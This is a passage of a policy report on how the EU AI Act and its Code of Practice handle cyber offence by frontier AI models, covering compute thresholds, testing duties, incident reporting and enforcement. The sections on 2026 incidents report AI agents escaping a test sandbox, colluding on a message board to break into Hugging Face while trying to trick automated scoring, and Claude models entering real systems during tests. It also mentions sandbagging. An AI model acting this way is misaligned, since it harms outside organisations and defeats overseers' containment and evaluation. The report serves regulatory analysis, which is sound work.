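# Laws on Frontier AI Models and Cyber Offence: What Has Been Enacted

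## What would count as a law on cyber offence by frontier models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write prose, analyse data, answer legal questions and program a computer, whereas older AI systems did a single job. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the best-known frontier models and replace them every few months. Since 2024, the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws directed at these models, and several other countries have passed broader AI laws. It is less clear what any of these laws does about the models' ability to break into computer systems.

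Cyber offence means using a model to find and exploit flaws in software, or to attack computer systems, whether a person directs the attack or the model carries it out by itself. A model can gain this ability without its developer intending it. Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of its model Claude Mythos Preview to general strength in programming and reasoning, so a developer who improves a model's programming should expect its hacking to improve too. The same skill also helps defenders find flaws and repair them.

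In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested how well Claude Mythos Preview could carry out cyberattacks. Many of the institute's tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

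The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell how Mythos Preview would fare against a well-defended target. The scores are also already out of date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos has cleared all of the institute's attack simulations. In November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded even that pace.

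### The events of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that Anthropic did not yet have safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

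Anthropic widened access over the year. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the programme's extension to about 150 more organisations and reported that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In October Anthropic opened a three-tier scheme under which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer of the usual blocks. Anthropic itself had decided to hold the model back in April. The federal government acted in June, with an executive order and an export-control directive, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

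On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps) had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the break-in involved its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability in an isolated test environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of that environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers.

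OpenAI first said that the models had been looking for the answers to the test. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that some 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But the agents already had a way of producing answers. They were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honestly earned. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had peaked.

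The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing. The models did not have to escape, because a setup mistake had left an internet connection open, although the test instructions described a simulation without one.

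The three Claude models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The oldest carried on, while another inferred that it might be on the real internet but then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. The newest stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own conduct, and it was still arranging for METR to review the evidence when it published the account.

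### Attacks by people, attacks by models, and theft of models

Discussions of AI and "cyber" run together three problems that call for different rules.

One is misuse, where a person chooses a target, such as a bank or a hospital, and asks a model to find its weak point or gives the model network access to carry out the attack. Rules against misuse would require developers to test how much a model can help an attacker, train it to refuse, watch for suspicious accounts and perhaps vet customers before giving them the strongest version. Anthropic's restricted release in April was a measure of this sort.

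Another is an attack that nobody ordered, as in July. The models acted "on their own" only in a limited sense. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that in both companies' incidents the models seemed intent on finishing their assigned tests and showed no sign of independent goals. People had told them to hack something, but not those organisations. Vetting customers would not have helped, since there was no customer, but better containment of the test environment and someone watching the runs live would have.

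Model security, the protection of the model itself against theft or tampering, is another separate matter. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier AI and found security measures of this kind in all but one. So "cybersecurity" in an AI law may well refer to protecting the developer's servers, not to the model's ability to attack other people's.

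California's 2025 frontier AI statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mentions a cyberattack by a model in its definition of catastrophic risk and deals with cybersecurity practices for unreleased model weights in a different provision. The two subjects are related, because a thief who steals the weights of a model that is good at hacking also acquires its hacking ability. But a duty to guard the weights applies equally to a model that cannot hack.

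### Kinds of instrument

Governments and companies have used several kinds of document to deal with frontier AI, and they differ a good deal in force.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and courts apply. In the United States, a regulation is a detailed rule that an agency writes under powers given to it by a statute. For example, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that accept certain federal reporting rules in place of the state's own. In the European Union, a regulation is itself primary legislation and applies directly in every member state. The EU's AI Act is a regulation in this sense, so it functions like a statute.

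An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can direct officials to test models, buy them or negotiate with their makers, but it cannot create new duties for private companies unless a statute already gives the president that power. A later president can also easily revoke it. President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

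A code of practice explains how to comply with a binding law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, a provider can show that it complies with the AI Act by following a code that has passed an official assessment, or by other adequate means. Signing the code is optional, but providers must comply with the Act either way, which people who call the European code "voluntary" sometimes omit.

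Voluntary commitments impose no legal duty. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 leading AI companies, by CSIS's count, promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A company that broke the promise would risk little beyond embarrassment. Lawmakers can later make such promises enforceable by requiring companies to write down their safety procedures and penalising those that depart from them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of corporate promises into something that a state can monitor and enforce.

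Finally, some general laws apply to AI without mentioning it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 make it a crime to enter a computer system without authority, whether the intruder uses a frontier model or does it by hand. These statutes fit the July incidents much less well, because they depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at either company seems to have intended a break-in. They also apply after the harm, and neither requires a developer to find out what a model can do before selling it. So the existence of computer-crime law does not settle whether anyone has legislated on models' capability for cyber offence.

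### Training compute

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, preferably so that developers know in advance whether the law applies. Nearly all such laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, explain the standard estimate. A model learns from text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, it performs roughly two operations for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, another name for the weights). Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, or four operations each. That makes six operations per parameter per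 token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, once its training passes 10^25 operations. The example model exceeds that threshold. The US state laws start at 10^26 operations, more than five times what the example used, so the same model would not be a frontier model in California. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on about 83 trillion tokens.

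The shortcut is fairly accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more careful calculation by Erben and colleagues. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count. Each stage of training also needs its own calculation, and SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the original run.

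Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models. But compute doesn't show which abilities a model has, and better methods keep lowering the amount needed for a given level of skill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, concluded that compute thresholds may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look.

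Thresholds based on training compute have a further weakness when applied to hacking. A model can do better at a hard problem if it has longer to work on it, which takes computing power after training. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and OpenAI let the models in its July test do far more reasoning than its customers can get. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing thresholds, found none that attaches a duty to the compute used to run a model. A model below a training threshold could therefore be more dangerous at hacking than its training compute suggests, if someone is willing to pay to run it for longer.

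The alternative is a capability threshold, which makes extra safeguards compulsory once testing shows that a model has reached a set level of ability. Testing measures the ability that people are worried about, but it cannot be done until the model exists, and its result depends on how hard the testers try.

### Four tests

Whether a jurisdiction has legislated on cyber offence by frontier models depends on how strictly such a law is defined. Four questions distinguish the possibilities, and a law would fully count as a rule on cyber offence if the answer to all four were yes.

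1. Does the text name offensive cyber capability? It should refer to cyberattacks, hacking or the exploitation of software flaws as something that a model might do or help with. Duties to protect the weights do not count, and neither does a general phrase such as "public safety", even if a regulator could read hacking into it. The place of the words matters too, since a preamble can mention hacking without obliging anyone to do anything about it.

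2. Does it bind, with a penalty? A company that ignores the rule has to face a fine or some other legal sanction. Where a voluntary code spells out a compulsory duty, the duty is what counts.

3. Does it require testing or mitigation before release? Mitigation means measures that reduce the danger, such as filters or restricted access. A duty to publish a report is weaker, because a developer could satisfy it by reporting that it had tested very little. After July it also matters whether the duty begins early enough to cover a model that is still under test inside the company, since in both companies' incidents the break-ins happened during testing.

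4. Is it in force? The day a law is signed, the day its duties begin and the day an authority may first impose a fine can lie years apart. The date that counts here is early December 2026, and a statute that takes effect in January 2027 does not pass.

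## What does EU law require of models that could aid cyberattacks?

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. They bind any company that supplies such a model in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges for it. Developers of the most capable models have to test them, reduce the dangers they pose, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The articles that impose these duties don't mention hacking, but the Act's preamble does, and the Code of Practice covers it at much greater length. Whether EU law obliges a developer to test a model for cyber offence therefore depends on how the articles, the preamble and the Code relate to one another.

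### The models that the Act covers

The Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models only to those "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the official wording of the two definitions behind that label. One of these, "high-impact capabilities" (point 64), means capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model. It applies to the model as a whole and includes no separate measure of hacking ability.

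"Systemic risk" (point 65) is a risk specific to those capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use those products.

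Hacking fits this definition only in part. Quite weak models can write a convincing phishing email, so the danger of phishing is not specific to frontier models. Finding thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and browsers, as Claude Mythos Preview did, fits much better, because it took one of the most advanced models of its time and because a flaw in an operating system endangers everyone who runs it.

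Under Article 51, a model belongs in the category if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. It is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus left this threshold unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might soon exceed it.

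The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*), which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute and the model's types of input and output. The Commission adds, in its answers to common questions about the Act, that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

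The Commission's power to designate models is the Act's best means of covering a small model that hacks well because it has good tools and a long time to run. The power is limited, though, because the Commission must find that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and great skill in one field may not be enough. A model that can do nothing but hack could not be designated at all, because the definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality".

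Article 52 makes developers come forward. Take the example model from the earlier calculation, with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. It passes the threshold a little over halfway through its training:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^11) ≈ 8.3 × 10^12 tokens

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. A company that has reserved enough chips for 1.8 × 10^25 operations knows this before the training run ends, and probably before it starts.

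When notifying the Commission, the developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its high-impact capabilities. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. A developer whose model was designated by the Commission can request a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models in the category.

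### The four duties of Article 55

Article 55(1) imposes four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk. "Provider" is the Act's word for a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it do harm), in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
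- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Developers of models with systemic risk must meet all of these requirements even if they publish the weights under an open-source licence. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation requirements, but only for models without systemic risk.

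The only duty that mentions "cyber" is the one on cybersecurity, which is about securing the model itself. Recital 115 explains it in terms of leaks, unauthorised releases and theft. Any duty to address cyber offence must therefore come from the duties to evaluate the model and to mitigate systemic risk, and it exists only if cyber offence counts as a systemic risk.

Article 55 sets no date by which the evaluation must be finished, but the Act's preamble does address timing. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the Act should require the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". When the Commission announced an action plan on AI and cybersecurity in July 2026, it also stated that developers must evaluate advanced models and assess their safeguards before release, as The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports.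 Article 55's reference to "development" suggests that the duties start even earlier, although the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research before they reach the market.

### Recital 110

The phrase "offensive cyber capabilities" appears in recital 110 of the EU AI Act. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, a law firm's edition of the chapter on general-purpose models, prints the recitals beside the articles, which makes them easy to compare. The recital gives a long list of dangers that includes weapons of mass destruction, models that copy themselves, and disinformation. On hacking, it refers to the ways a model can enable people to discover vulnerabilities, exploit them or put them to "operational use". The legislators cautiously present the list as what "international approaches have so far identified" as needing attention.

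Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law that explain the legislators' reasons. In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital may clarify a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it added that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the law's actual provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it also ruled out using a preamble to interpret those provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording.

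Recital 110 can therefore help to settle what "systemic risk" means. If a developer skipped every test of hacking ability and argued that "public security" in Article 3 has nothing to do with computers, the recital would be strong evidence against that argument, and the wording of Article 3 easily fits the recital. But to fine the developer, the Commission would have to show a breach of Article 55, not just of the recital. Neither Article 55 nor the recital specifies how good at hacking a model has to be before the risk is systemic, or what the developer should then do.

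Commentary on the Act often fails to mention that its reference to offensive cyber capabilities is not a rule. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, for example, correctly says that the Act "refers to" these capabilities, but a reader could easily mistake that reference for a rule.

The legislators left the details to a code of practice. Article 56 requires the AI Office to aim for codes that cover the duties in Article 55, including the type and nature of systemic risks and how to assess and manage them, while taking account of international approaches. The dangers listed in recital 110 fed into the Code this way, and the Code's list of risks cites both the recital and Article 56.

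### Cyber offence in the Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is about systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives that chapter's full English text. The chapter has ten commitments, divided into more detailed "measures", and four appendices.

Appendix 1.4 comes closest in EU law to defining the problem. It names four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It defines cyber offence as risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems such as power or water infrastructure. The definition includes significantly lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors and significantly increasing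 the impact attackers can achieve.

These two additions cover different sorts of attacker. A model lowers the barriers when it lets someone with little training do what used to take an expert, and it raises the impact when it lets a competent group attack a thousand companies in the time it used to take to attack one. The appendix gives four examples of how this could happen: automated discovery of vulnerabilities, generation of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), operational use, and scaling up attacks.

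The definition fits misuse best. It fits less well when a model breaks into a company because its test environment was badly sealed, since no malicious actor is behind the attack and the attack may not be large in scale. Other parts of the Code come closer to covering this case. Loss of control covers people's inability to direct a model reliably or shut it down. The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk begins with offensive cyber capabilities, and it also includes collusion with other models and "lawlessness", meaning conduct without reasonable regard for the law or for other people's interests. Collusion probably seemed speculative in 2025, a year before some 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a single attack.

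### One model from training to the decision on risk

Suppose now that the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model has signed the Code and wants to release the model in the EU.

The company's first task is to write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must also make clear who is responsible for what. The Code accepts, for example, an arrangement in which an executive such as a chief risk officer is in charge of monitoring the risks and cannot also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets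 these rules and provides a checklist for them.

During training, the developer runs quick tests at points chosen in advance. For instance, it might give the model a set of capture-the-flag exercises each time the training compute doubles. If the scores jump, the developer has to examine the model more closely. It must carry out the full assessment before release.

That assessment begins with identifying risks. A signatory must treat cyber offence as a risk of its model because it is one of four specified risks, whereas for most other dangers the developer has to work out whether its model poses them. For each of the four, the signatory then writes scenarios of how the harm might come about. For cyber offence, one scenario might involve a small criminal gang that uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software and write ransomware that exploits it. Another might involve a professional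 group that already knows how to attack an electricity company and uses the model to attack forty at once.

The Code then requires tests that are at least state of the art and include open-ended probing as well as fixed exercises. Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model's refusal to hack doesn't show whether it could. They also need enough time, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks.

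The requirement that matters most for hacking is in Appendix 3 of the Code, under which testers must get as much out of the model as the attackers in the developer's scenarios could. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it ran out of tokens, so a test that allows too few tokens can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers meet the requirement by adjusting the computing power, tools and supporting software available to the model, and by fine-tuning it. They also have to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A quick run with default settings will not satisfy the Code if the attackers in the scenario are a well-funded professional group.

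The developer combines the results with other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate".

The company then compares the model with its risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. For cyber offence, every signatory must have measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The framework must describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company's models will pass the highest tier reached so far. A company might, for example, put models that solve expert exercises in its lowest tier, models that can take over an undefended company network in the next, and models that can do the same against alert defenders in the highest.

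The Code sets no risk tiers of its own, so each company decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out soon after publication that companies at least have to commit themselves in advance and cannot adjust their tolerance just before a launch. This may overstate the constraint, because a signatory can still change its tiers by updating its framework, provided that it records what changed and why and sends the new version to the AI Office.

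Some companies' safety policies contain "marginal risk" clauses, based on the argument that a model adds little danger to what already exists, for instance because a rival has released something comparable. The AI Office was concerned about these clauses and discussed them with signatories in July 2026. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, it accepts them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. This is a substantial restriction for cyber offence, because competing models have been reaching similar levels within months of each other.

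Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case tests missed something, the model's abilities improve after the assessment, or users get round the safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the developer may go ahead. Otherwise, it must withhold the model or restrict its release, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

### Safeguards, the Model Report and outside testers

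If the model falls in the middle tier and the developer concludes that it cannot release it as it is, the Code requires safety mitigations that are robust against people who try to defeat them. It gives examples but doesn't make any particular one compulsory. The developer could train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, keep the weights private at first, or open access in stages, beginning with vetted users. Anthropic took the last approach when it restricted the release of Mythos Preview in April, and Mondaq uses that release to illustrate the Code in practice. Anthropic has signed the Code, so the restriction was also a way to meet a legal duty in the EU, though it looked purely voluntary.

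The Code covers model security in a separate commitment. Developers must protect the model against at least insiders and a defined group of outsiders. This group consists of about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. The required measures include encrypting the weights in storage and transit, limiting who can reach them and keeping a register of every copy. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

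The developer then writes a Model Report for the AI Office, which has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must include all test results that bear on the systemic risks, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The random examples are a sensible precaution because they let officials see how the model behaved instead of relying on a score.

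The Code requires testing and mitigation before release, but the AI Office does not have to approve the model. The office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. Officials may well be reading about a model's hacking ability after customers have started using it.

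This makes outside testing more important. With two exceptions, external evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk. They must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management, and the developer must give them adequate access, information and time.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The reference can be a model that has been through the whole process, or one that was on the market before the Code came out, provided the developer knows it well and has no other reason to doubt its safety. The new model must score no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It must not raise any materially different scenario of harm, and nothing else known about it may suggest a material increase in risk. A developer could use this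 for a smaller, cheaper version of a model it already sells. A new frontier model would hardly ever qualify on cyber offence, because hacking scores are rising so quickly.

The other exception is for a developer that cannot find outside evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It may then go ahead without them, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test frontier models for hacking at this level, so developers could end up relying on this exception in practice. The Commission's July 2026 action plan includes an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity, which should start work in 2027.

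After release, the developer must monitor how people use the model and give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. For its most capable models, it must update the Model Report at least every six months unless nothing relevant has changed, and sooner if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds. The Code gives running a model with more computing power as an example of a change that can trigger an update. This partly answers the objection that training compute doesn't reflect what a model can do with more time.

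Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and CSET criticised the chapter for this. Outsiders trying to judge how well a company tested its model's hacking ability depend mostly on what the company chooses to disclose.

### Reporting incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The Code sets deadlines, which run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the deadlines.

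| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

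A cyberattack that permanently shuts down a power grid would fall under the two-day limit. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of the resolution, it must submit a final report that analyses the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

The row on cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart in the Act. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results, and it lists only those in the other three rows. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions take precedence. The Code is plainly meant to cover a model that breaks into a network, copies some files and leaves, but the company responsible could argue that this was not a serious incident in the Act's sense, because nobody died and nothing was seriously damaged.

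Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in at Hugging Face reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the AI Office. It had learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so its initial report was due by 25 July if the five-day limit applied.

### What a signature changes

The Code's legal effect comes from Article 55(2), which lets providers rely on an approved code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard written by a European standards body at the Commission's request). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, confirms that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate for this purpose.

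In its rules on general-purpose models, the Act uses the phrase "presumption of conformity" only for harmonised standards, so CSET overstates the benefit of signing the Code when it describes it that way. A company that follows a harmonised standard counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise, while following the Code only gives it a recognised way to argue that it complies. The difference may be slight in practice, because the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. It also promised patience with companies that needed time after signing to put every measure in place. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

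A provider that does not sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with the Code's one by one. The provider may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

This arrangement gives the Code more force on cyber offence than the word "voluntary" suggests. A company that did not sign the Code and ran no hacking tests would have to explain to the Commission why it left out one of the four risks that the approved Code requires every signatory to assess. The Code is not law, and a court might accept that a model is so poor at programming that testing it would be pointless, but it is hard to imagine any argument succeeding for a frontier model in late 2026. The binding duty to assess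 cyber offence therefore comes from Article 55, the recital supports that reading, and the Code supplies the detail, though no court has yet confirmed that the three fit together in this way.

The Code is also less permanent than a statute, as signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office is to review it at least every two years, and any new version will apply only to those who sign it. The Act allows the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by an implementing act, but the Commission still describes the Code as voluntary.

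About 26 companies initially signed the Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European firms whose models are far from the frontier, and the safety chapter is optional for them. At the end of July, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety and security work matches the Code.

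xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, 2025). That is the chapter relevant to cyber offence, so xAI is in the same position there as the full signatories and has to prove its compliance by other means only on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories either. If any of these three supplies a model with systemic risk in the EU, Article 55 applies to it in full, and it has to demonstrate compliance to the AI Office by means other than the Code. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it sent providers its first formal questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

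## Do the EU rules reach models that hack during testing?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the duties in Article 55 had applied for eleven months, but the Commission could not enforce them until its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August. By early December it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents but had not opened formal proceedings against either. The Act exempts research and testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these incidents. It probably gives much stronger protection to a prototype that a company never releases than to a model already on sale.

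### The powers that began in August 2026

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a provider complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give them access. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

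Article 93 covers what the provider must then change, and it expressly allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the AI Office can restrict models from the European market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that it cannot, and that fines are the most it can impose. The text of the Act supports McNeil and Stan, but Scannell is close to right about how much force the power has, because the Commission makes a request and the sanction for refusing it is a fine. He also doubts that a ban would achieve much if people could still find the model on the internet, which is a serious problem for models with downloadable weights.

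The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds information, refuses access to its model or ignores a measure under Article 93. The 7% fines mentioned in some news reports are for practices the Act prohibits outright, such as social scoring, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

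Article 101 requires the Commission to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For the July incidents, this standard is much easier to meet than the one in computer-crime law, because sealing a test environment badly could well count as negligence.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, made little difference to developers of frontier models. It entered into force on 27 July and mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, until December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. One relevant change is that the AI Office now supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, so if OpenAI builds an agent on its own model, one authority oversees both.

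The office is small for this work. In late July the unit that evaluates frontier models employed 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave Parliament a slightly higher figure of more than 40 for the AI safety unit, out of over 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. On 31 July the Commission announced 38 more staff, according to McNeil. It has also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help spot signs that a model is evading human control (The Irish Times, 2026).

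### Access to Mythos and the July action plan

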